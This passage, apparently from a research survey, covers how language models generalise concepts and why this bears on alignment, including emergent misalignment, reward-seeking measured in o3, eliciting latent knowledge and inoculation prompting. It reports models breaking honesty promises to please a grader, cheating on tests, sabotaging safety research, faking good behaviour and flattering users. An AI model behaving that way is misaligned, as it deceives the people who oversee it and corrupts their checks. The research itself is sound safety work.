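Fine-tuning on almost anything can make a model forget some of what it learned before, including its safety training. Such forgetting probably adds to the misalignment, but it doesn't explain why bad examples do so much more harm than good ones. Wang and colleagues found that good advice did no damage, although it involved as much extra training as bad advice, and that models that had never had safety training became misaligned too. Both results count against forgetting as the main cause. Zhang and colleagues did find some sign of forgetting. When they fine-tuned models on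 human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though the answers with the fewest votes caused more.

The category these models pick up isn't exactly what people mean by "evil", either. Zhang and colleagues scored one fine-tuned model's answers for harmlessness, and the average ranged from 73 to 99 depending on the question. A consistently evil model would presumably help with a plainly harmful request, but according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, these models may still refuse one while giving malicious answers to open-ended questions.

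### How far a behaviour spreads

The broad category can also be a non-moral one, such as a historical period. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. Old bird names, old technology and old opinions appear in the same books because people wrote those books in the same period. "Text from the nineteenth century" is therefore a good natural category by Boyd's account, and the date is the mechanism that holds its properties together. A model can learn this category even if the person who chose the examples was thinking only about birds.

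Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely bad behaviour in one area follows bad behaviour in another. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice, under many different settings, and recorded how often each gave unsafe answers in the trained area and elsewhere. The two rates fell close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained area)

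where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. The values of α and β depended on the two areas but were much the same for most of the models. Suppose, for illustration, that α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 90% of the time will then give unsafe advice about home repairs 61% of the time. If gentler training brings the first figure down to 50%, the second falls to 31%.

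The usual ways of restraining training, such as shortening it or penalising large weights, mostly moved a model along the line, reducing the spread only by making the model learn less of what it was meant to. Restricting the changes to the last three layers worked better. For medical advice and home repairs, β was 0.37 when the researchers changed only the last three layers and 0.63 when they changed only the first three. It isn't clear why. When they steered a model instead of retraining it, the effect was strongest in the middle layers, and β did not fall steadily with depth.

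The line predicts some behaviours better than others. Fitted to four of the models, it typically accounted for 67% of the variation in unsafe answers by the fifth. For sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, the figure was 94%. A model that flattered people about legal questions also flattered them about as often on other subjects, whichever layers the researchers changed. "Flatter the user" therefore seems to be a category that doesn't depend on the subject.

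Developers often fine-tune a model under a fixed instruction, such as one to act as a particular character, and the new behaviour may appear only under that instruction. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao and Wu (2026) propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context, and local personas for particular contexts. On their account, the effects of training spread widely if it alters the default persona, but tend not to if it alters a local one. They studied 120 fine-tuned models and found that the similarity between the local persona and the default helped to predict how far a behaviour would spread. They also found that fine-tuning a model in its default context first could make later training in other contexts spread further, another example of early training affecting what a network learns from later examples.

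### What the grader wants

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on large collections of tasks, such as fixing programs and solving math problems. A grader, usually automatic, scores each attempt. The intended category differs from task to task, but every successful attempt also belongs to the category "what the grader rewards".

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means working out what would be rewarded and acting on it. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a reward to seek. A model that avoids cheating on a programming test only because it predicts that the grader would notice is reward-seeking but not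 reward hacking, and its behaviour looks exactly like honesty.

To tell such a model from an honest one, researchers need a case where the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created one by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents to give them different beliefs. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. Stating the preferences in a prompt might not have worked, because the model could have disbelieved them or recognised a test. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

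They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap matters more than the individual percentages, because both sets of documents discussed honesty at length, which seems to have made the models more honest overall.

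Højmark and colleagues have some evidence that the later version was not just more willing to believe documents. They also invented preferences about trivial matters of programming style, and tested these on 14 sets of coding tasks. Over the course of training, the models sided increasingly with the grader against users and developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, the models' preference between them changed much less. In a separate test on an open model, gpt-oss-120b, the grader's preferences shifted the behaviour of a version trained to cheat on tests by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

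The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too different from o3's, or the result may depend on details of the method. For now, the evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes mainly from one run of one model.

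There are theoretical reasons to expect the effect, though. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has about ten chances to earn a reward. Asking "what does the grader want?" can earn one on all 1,000 attempts, so it may become dominant even if the model rarely thinks that way at first. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the tasks makes reward-seeking dominate by the end of training, however unlikely it is at the start, and the variety needed follows a simple scaling law. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. These measurements could help test arguments like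 this one, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

In CoinRun, varying the coin's position taught the network to pursue the coin because "go right" then failed on some levels. But "do what the grader rewards" never fails in training, whatever tasks the developers add. Extra variety therefore removes accidental categories but leaves both the intended category and this rival. When the grader makes mistakes, training favours the rival, just as it does when human raters make mistakes.

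### Good conduct spreads too

The preference for broad categories is not harmful in itself. Examples of good conduct might make a model generally decent, just as a few thousand examples of bad advice can make one generally malicious. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they used 200 harmless examples to undo the damage from training on insecure code.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI wrote realistic conversations that put traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure. They mixed a small amount of this material into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests of deception, cheating, harmful advice and similar behaviour than a model that had the same amount of training without the added material.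 Training on conversations about health alone improved the model's behaviour on other subjects, and training on conversations about everything except health and science improved its answers about health.

The good behaviour was also fairly hard to undo. Prompts telling the model to play a harmful character had less effect on it, although it responded as well as before to prompts asking for better answers. When the researchers took a model with this training and fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, its medical answers got worse, but its behaviour on other subjects held up far better than a comparison model's, so the bad advice stayed much closer to being a narrow category. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the training in good behaviour.

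In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with their own conversations. They found much weaker effects on two other models. They suspect that their material was not good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show which category the models learned. A model would do better on most of the 53 tests whether it had learned "be honest" or "give answers that graders count as honest". The resistance to harmful prompts is a little more informative, because it shows that the behaviour doesn't disappear as soon as someone asks for something else. A stronger test would combine the two lines of research by giving the trained model false beliefs about what its grader rewards and seeing whether it stays honest.

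Whether broad generalisation helps also depends on how clean the training data are. A few bad examples would make a narrow learner misbehave only in similar cases, but they could affect everything a broad learner does. Wang and colleagues found that when they mixed good and bad advice, the amount of bad advice determined whether misalignment appeared. Broad generalisation therefore magnifies whatever the examples have in common, including faults that the people who wrote them never noticed.

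### The same question, slightly changed

A good average across many tests can also hide uneven behaviour near a boundary. If a model has learned a category, changing an irrelevant detail should not change how well it sorts a case. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that need the same skill at the same level of difficulty but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture.

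The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get every answer right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. The average for these five models was 86%. If each attempt independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The actual average is much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in a few groups of questions, with the models almost perfectly reliable on the rest.

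The models are probably more consistent in ordinary use than this test suggests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers also came from misperceiving something in a picture. But the test covers only questions with undisputed answers. To measure consistency about "manipulation" in the same way, researchers would first have to decide which changes to a case are irrelevant. If a salesman's emotional appeal becomes a doctor's, some people will think the right answer has changed.

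## Concepts when the picture of the world changes

Even a system that has learned exactly the intended category can lose track of it when it learns more about the world. The usual example is a machine for making diamond. Diamond seems to have an exact definition, as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The article *ontology identification* describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not about what is inside them. Their AI models the world as a collection of atoms, each with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6, so the programmers tell the AI to maximise the number of type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

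Then the AI discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects, so nothing in it counts as diamond under the old definition. Common sense suggests that "carbon" should now mean a nucleus with six protons, but according to the article, nobody has a general formula for this step, known there as utility rebinding.

An AI that can't change its picture of the world may keep working anyway. Suppose an AI is meant to make diamond but can only consider universes whose basic parts are atoms. The simplest such universe that fits the results of quantum experiments contains a giant computer, built of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends its output to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamond in the imaginary universe around that computer, and it is hard to guess what it would do in ours as a result.

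Even the common-sense answer leaves open whether a crystal of carbon-14 is diamond. Carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon, but two extra neutrons. It forms the same bonds, though it is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. The old definition doesn't settle the question because the old model had no neutrons. The answer depends on what the diamond is for. A jeweller might not mind the difference, but someone who wanted the crystal to last a million years would.

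According to the article, an AI would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revised physics, and the new representation could break the programmers' definition just as badly. Defining the goal by what a camera shows would avoid this problem, because the camera's signals keep the same form whatever the AI comes to believe. But then the AI could succeed by holding a picture of a diamond in front of the camera.

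### A map between two models

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), the proposal is to translate the goal through a map between the old model and the new one. Each model is a finite set of states. For every action, it gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and it also gives the probabilities of what the sensors will show in each state. The goal assigns a value to each old state. The map, φ, converts each new state into probabilities over the old ones, so that

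value of a new state = sum over old states of φ(old state | new state) × value of the old state

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map from the old states to the new ones. One can then predict what an action will do in a new state either by using the new model directly or by translating the state into the old model, predicting the result there, and translating that back. The best pair of maps makes these two predictions agree as closely as possible for every state and action, and does the same for predictions that start in the old model. The models' predictions of what the sensors will show should also agree. De Blanc measures disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the translated prediction matches the model's own and infinite when the translated prediction rules out something that the model allows.

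Suppose the old model has two rooms, Left and Right, that look the same, and a button that moves the agent from one to the other. The goal is to be in Right. The new model has two states, A and B, and the button switches between them. Three possible maps are:

| Map | Pressing the button in A, predicted through the old model | The new model's prediction | Total disagreement | Best place to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
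| A is Left, B is Right | B | B | 0 | B |
| A is Right, B is Left | B | B | 0 | A |
| Each is half Left, half Right | A or B, equally likely | B | 4 bits | No difference |

The first two maps fit perfectly but lead to opposite instructions. The compromise fits worse, with one bit of disagreement for each of the two states in each direction, and it makes the goal meaningless. The agent can't choose between the first two maps from how the rooms behave. But if it sees a lamp in Right and also in B, the second map wrongly predicts darkness, and only the first map still fits.

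De Blanc tested the method on a corridor that an agent believes has four squares but turns out to have five. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A program searched for good maps from ten random starting points, and the best one it found translates the squares as follows. The last column applies this map to a second goal, which de Blanc did not consider:

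| New square | Old square | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the right half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Second | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Second or third, about equally likely | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | Third | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Fourth | 1 | 1 |

De Blanc's own goal, the right end, is preserved. For the second goal, the middle square is worth about a half only because the corridor is symmetrical. The agent may care a great deal whether that square counts as part of the right half, but the map contains no information about this.

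Choosing a map can also settle a question of value without anyone noticing. If the old model predicts only how atoms bond, the best map will translate carbon-14 as carbon, which suits the jeweller but not the person who wanted the crystal to last. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

### Goals that refer to a human model

De Blanc assumes that programmers wrote the old model and know what its states mean. But the things people care about are mostly latent variables in models that nobody has written down. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what in the world, or in an AI's model, corresponds to these variables.

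People want others to be happy, not just to look happy. They can care about strangers they will never meet, though this may not show in their choices because they can't affect those strangers. A latent variable in a person's model of the world may also correspond to nothing real. For example, someone may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, and it isn't clear what a helpful AI should do. If the AI uses the person's model, it will make bad predictions, but if it uses a more accurate one, the goal may have no meaning.

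Asking people to judge the results doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide in a remote country. The person will rank that world low only if the pictures show the genocide. The AI may then learn that people only want genocide kept out of the news. People could rank the AI's actions instead, but then they would have to predict the consequences. Some actions may not fit their model of the world at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a medieval farmer's.

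Wentworth thinks there is hope in some cases. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and a very different mind could notice that examining one tree helps predict what others are like.

### Asking an AI what it knows

If an AI's model contains the facts we care about, we could try training it to report them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this is difficult. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if a plan is carried out. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a plan that lets a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera would produce an equally good video. The predictor must in some sense represent the trick, since it predicted the video correctly.

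The proposed remedy is a reporter, an additional network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

- A direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's model. If that model records what is at each point in space, the translator checks the points inside the vault.
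- A human simulator looks at the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

In every training case, what people believe is also true, so the two reporters give the same answers and training corrects neither one. They differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people, which is when we most need the reporter. As with human ratings, any mistakes in the training answers would favour the human simulator.

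The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* warns that a search for any such map might find the human simulator, which translates the observations correctly and then fills in the rest as a person would.

A preference for simple reporters may not help if the AI is large enough. The human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the dictionary may grow with the AI's model while the human model stays the same size, so the simulator could end up simpler than the translator.

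They also considered rewarding reporters that use information from early in the predictor's reasoning, before it has worked out what the camera will show. Their counterexample is a thief who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still undecided. A reporter that answers "safe" whenever the diamond either is safe or will look safe can therefore finish sooner than an honest one. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses another suggestion, which was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. A dishonest reporter could meet this test by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

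### What later work found

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the people or systems that judge the answers make mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that does as well as possible under their feedback will be dishonest. If the judges make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that says what they would believe. The second result assumes that training doesn't favour any of the AIs that do equally well. Real training does favour some, as the experiments on simplicity showed, so the theorem shows that something other than the feedback has to favour honesty, not that honesty is unlikely. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so their results don't cover the diamond problem.

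Experiments give some reason to think that language models represent truth separately from human belief. Researchers often look for a concept in a model with a probe, a simple formula that reads it off the model's internal activity. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe for whether people of some era believed a false claim had almost nothing in common with a probe for whether a claim is true. A direct translator would need this kind of separation. But the truth probe may instead detect how plausible a claim sounds. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) also tested 16 models in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* and found that common probing methods gave no reliable measure of truth that carried over to new settings.

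*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that try to get true answers from a model without reliable labels for the questions of interest. Some use no labels, and others train on easy questions, such as which of two numbers is larger. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. On political statements, nearly every method tracked the speaker's political leaning better than the facts, even when the researchers prompted the model about the facts. The methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent in the model. These tests used a fairly small model, so larger ones may do better.

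Other researchers have trained models to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), these models beat earlier inspection methods at uncovering secrets that researchers had trained a model to keep. The researchers could check the answers because they already knew the secrets. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a related technique was poor at separating true accounts from false ones, even when a transcript showed which were true. Nobody could check claims about a model's plans in the same way, because that would require knowing the plans by some other means.

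Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to make use of the tendency to please a judge. A model that outputs what its judge would believe is harmless if it treats the judge as never wrong. They trained a model to check a user's answers to one-digit additions, with a faulty reward for agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt gave the judge's suggestibility, which set the size of that reward. After training, they told the model that its judge was not suggestible at all, a case it had never seen. On average it accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without this information, though three of the nine runs failed to improve. But the researchers knew exactly how their reward was faulty, and people may not know how a powerful AI could fool them.

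### Temperature, caloric and persons

A natural latent would solve part of the translation problem in advance. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem shows that a natural latent is a function of the latents in any later theory that makes the same predictions about the relevant observations and fully explains how those observations are connected. A direct translation therefore exists, though training might still produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person would say instead of translating.

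Temperature can be defined in a way that survives a change of physical theory. De Blanc mentions an AI whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. That definition may fail in a quantum model, where atoms are no longer basic objects. But we can also define the temperature of a gas at rest as what separate patches of it have in common. When nineteenth-century physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules, their theory had to contain something that determined this shared quantity, which turned out to be the molecules' average energy of motion. A quantum theory of the same gas must also contain something that determines it. Programmers who defined the goal this way would not have to know which theory came next. This is not guaranteed to work for a gas that is still mixing violently, because separate patches may not share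 a temperature.

Eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot things to cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. When hot iron cools in a well-insulated bucket of water, you can calculate how much heat passed between them from the temperature change in either the iron or the water. The amount is therefore redundant, and it survives in modern physics as the energy transferred. But the fluid theory also implied that a piece of metal holds a limited stock of caloric. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon went on producing heat for as long as the drill turned. The old and new theories disagree about the cannon, so the theorem doesn't apply, and "the amount of caloric in the cannon" corresponds to nothing. An AI with the goal of preserving the world's caloric, like one with the goal of making ghosts happy, would be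 pursuing something that doesn't exist.

"Person" is a harder concept, because it can fail without causing any false prediction. *Ontology identification* compares chimpanzees to carbon-14. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes than we do and no language like ours. People could agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much to care about the chimpanzee. Anyone who redefined "person" in terms of brain parts would be deciding that question, perhaps without meaning to.

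Copying people would cause a worse difficulty. At present you can identify Alice by her body or her memories, and both pick out the same individual, so "which person this is" behaves much like a natural latent. If a machine scanned Alice's brain, destroyed her body and built two exact duplicates, both would remember her wedding and say they were Alice. Observers with different views of personal identity could all predict everything the duplicates would do, yet disagree about whether Alice died, whether she now exists twice, and whether switching off one duplicate after an hour would be a killing or the loss of an hour's memories.

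De Blanc's method would not help. If the old model allows Alice to be in only one place, the best map can only assign each duplicate an equal probability of being her, as it did with the middle square of the corridor. A new model could allow for two Alices, but someone would still have to decide whether both are married to her husband.

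## Methods for getting the intended category

People can settle a doubtful case only if they hear about it in time. One approach is therefore to build systems that detect when their training doesn't settle a case, and then ask people about it.

### Finding the ambiguity

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) use the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for detecting when the labels so far don't settle how to classify a new case. The most exact method they discuss is "knows what it knows" learning, in which the learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far. If all the rules agree about a new case, it answers. If they disagree, it asks a person for the label and drops the rules that got it wrong.

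In the toy factory, where every red toy is a ball and every ball is red, three "and" rules fit the labels: "red", "round", and "red and round". The learner can sort everything the factory makes without help. A red cube fits only "red", so the learner asks about it. If the answer is "yes", only "red" is left. If it is "no", the learner asks about a green ball to decide between "round" and "red and round". Two questions are enough, but a learner that considered every possible category would have to ask about all eight kinds of toy that the factory doesn't make.

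The method fails if the right rule is not on the list. Suppose the teacher means "red *or* round". The teacher answers "yes" for the red cube, which leaves only "red" on the list, and the learner then rejects the green ball without asking. Taylor and colleagues want a learner that detects when none of its rules is correct, but the methods they found either needed a correct rule on the list or could require an enormous number of labels.

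A neural network could represent far too many rules to list, so Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one to find just a few. Their method, DivDis, gives a network several "heads", each producing its own answer. Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. Every head learns to label these correctly. The heads also see unlabelled photographs from the setting where people will use the network, including some cows in deserts, and training pushes the heads' answers on these towards statistical independence. One head may end up sorting by animal and another by background. A person then labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that labels those most accurately.

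Lee and colleagues aim for independence because a head that simply reversed another's answers would disagree with it completely while relying on the same feature. They measure dependence by the mutual information between two heads' answers, *a* and *b*:

I = sum over all pairs of answers of P(a, b) × log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose the new toys are equally often red balls, red cubes, green balls and green cubes. A head for "red" and a head for "round" share no information, while heads for "red" and "red and round" share about 0.31 bits. Training two heads would therefore favour "red" and "round". Neither head would be right if the teacher meant "red and round".

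In tests where an unintended feature matched the label perfectly during training, DivDis did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two ordinary fine-tuning methods did with 128. But it needs someone to already have unlabelled examples where the intended category and the unintended feature don't match, such as photographs of cows in deserts. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong worked on a similar idea under the name "concept extrapolation".

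Even if the questions are good, the system still has to interpret the answers. "Yes" might mean that the red cube belongs to the category, or only that the person who looked at it thought so. In the example of the diamond in the vault, if the system asked about a convincing fake video, people would tell it that the diamond was safe. It would then drop the correct rule and keep the one that predicts what people believe.

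### Staying away from the boundary

A system can also avoid doubtful cases. Taylor and colleagues imagine showing an AI 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make more screwdrivers. The simplest concept that fits might include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheap to make but useless. The narrowest concept includes only the 10,000 originals, which the AI can't copy exactly, so it could make nothing. They want a "conservative concept" between the two, and one of their suggestions is to include only unambiguous members. In the toy factory, the AI would make only red balls, which all three surviving rules include, so it would satisfy the teacher whichever rule the teacher meant.

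This works only if the learner already has a short list of sensible rules. If all 256 categories are still possible, the only unambiguous members are the kinds of toy the teacher has already labelled "yes". Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether conservative concepts form a natural kind.

The method also helps less with values than with simple objects such as screwdrivers. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* applies it to Yudkowsky's smile-maximising AI. If the AI had to produce ordinary smiles by ordinary means, it might give people heroin and breed more people, which is closer to what its makers wanted than tiny molecular faces but still terrible. A narrow concept is also safer only when it describes what the AI should produce. An AI with a conservative concept of *harm* would avoid stabbing and poisoning people but might ignore new kinds of injury.

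### Training on human similarity judgements

Researchers can try to change a network's concepts instead of working around them. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, started with people's answers to the odd-one-out task. They adjusted a vision model to predict these answers, then used this "teacher" to label a huge number of new picture triplets. Finally, they trained other vision models to match the teacher's labels, including their uncertainty.

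Before this training, the models were often wrong about very broad groupings. One placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and afterwards it placed them near other animals. The researchers tested the models on three kinds of new triplet:

| Kind of triplet | Agreement with people before | After | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
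| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Things on either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The scores after training can exceed the agreement among people because the models had to match the majority's choice, and individuals often disagree with the majority. Random guessing would score 33%.

The models also got better at tasks that don't involve similarity judgements. With one labelled example per class, they improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that human categories can help a machine generalise, at least to the kinds of pictures people are used to.

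The teacher's own adjustment was only a linear transformation, which can stretch, rotate and combine a network's existing dimensions but can't add new information. So the original network must already have contained most of the information it needed to predict people's choices, but weighted it wrongly. It's unclear how far the method would extend to concepts like "person". Similarity also doesn't determine where a category's boundary lies. People can agree that a patient in a permanent coma is more like a sleeping patient than like a corpse, and still disagree about whether to keep the patient alive.

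### Blocking the unintended concept

If engineers can find the unwanted concept inside a network, they can try to stop training from using it. Casademunt and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2025, called concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from a network's internal activity while it learns. If *h* is the activity at some point in the network and *u* is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the network continues with

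h′ = h − (h · u)u

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The part of the activity along *u* is gone, and the rest is unchanged.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used the same operation against emergent misalignment. To find the directions, Nadaf gave a model the same text twice, describing the speaker once as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. After ordinary training on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing these directions throughout training reduced the figure to 0.0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

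But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, and its score for that fell from 0.90 to zero. This may be partly because Nadaf measured both kinds of behaviour on the same scale. Being a reckless adviser in one area may also be part of the general character that the method removed. Nadaf tested only one model.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, use a gentler method that kept the narrow behaviour. They chose 20 features from a sparse autoencoder, keeping only those that made a normal model misbehave when raised and a misaligned one behave better when lowered, or the reverse. They then added a penalty to the training objective. For a feature that rises with misalignment, it is

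λ × [ max(0, activity now − activity in the original model) ]²

so the penalty applies only if training makes the feature more active than it was. A larger λ blocks it more strongly. Averaged over six kinds of bad advice, a fairly strong penalty cut general misalignment by 93%, while the models' success at the narrow task fell by only about 4%. The same 20 features worked in all six areas, although the researchers had found them using financial advice alone.

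With longer training, the misalignment gradually returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features in the same layer that could produce it, and blocking these too kept it lower. The network seems to have learned another way to represent much the same thing. A fixed list of forbidden features may fail in the same way as a list of forbidden actions, where the learner moves to the nearest thing not on the list.

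### Changing what the examples mean

Suppose your training data consists of maths answers that are all in Spanish and in capital letters, and you want a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and left it out when they tested the model. The model answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

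The researchers suggest that this works because the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. Training changes a model to make the examples more likely, so if the instruction already makes the Spanish likely, training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. In an experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation too. The effect was weaker in a similar test with "Alice", who wrote in capitals.

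For insecure code, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still learned to write insecure code, but almost all the general misalignment disappeared. The examples were no longer evidence that the assistant was a villain by default, because it had been instructed to be one.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that the prompts that best produced the unwanted behaviour before training were usually the best at preventing it afterwards. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes, but changing one word, "Behave" to "Respond", made it much less effective.

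The best-known use of the method is in a study Anthropic published in November 2025. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that could be passed by cheating. The models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. When the prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the other misconduct.

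*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced this result with an open model and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The five runs without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment, while the inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

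Jose and Stastny also tried to teach a model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating on tests as a useful way to find faults. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models without inoculation, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. Evidently, changing what a model says about a category doesn't always change what the model infers from examples of that category.

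### What inoculated models learn

Inoculation is meant to teach a model to misbehave only when someone asks it to, but the training examples also fit the rule "misbehave when the prompt looks something like this". In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested which rule models learn, using a dataset that leads models to claim to be Hitler. They inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, nine of the ten almost never made the claim, while models without inoculation made it 31% of the time. Repeating the instruction brought the claim back almost every time, and the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", quite often did too.

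The boundary seems to depend on what the model treats as similar. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring back the unwanted behaviour if it puts the model into an internal state close to its state during training. Similarity between these internal states predicted the behaviour better than similarity of wording or meaning did.

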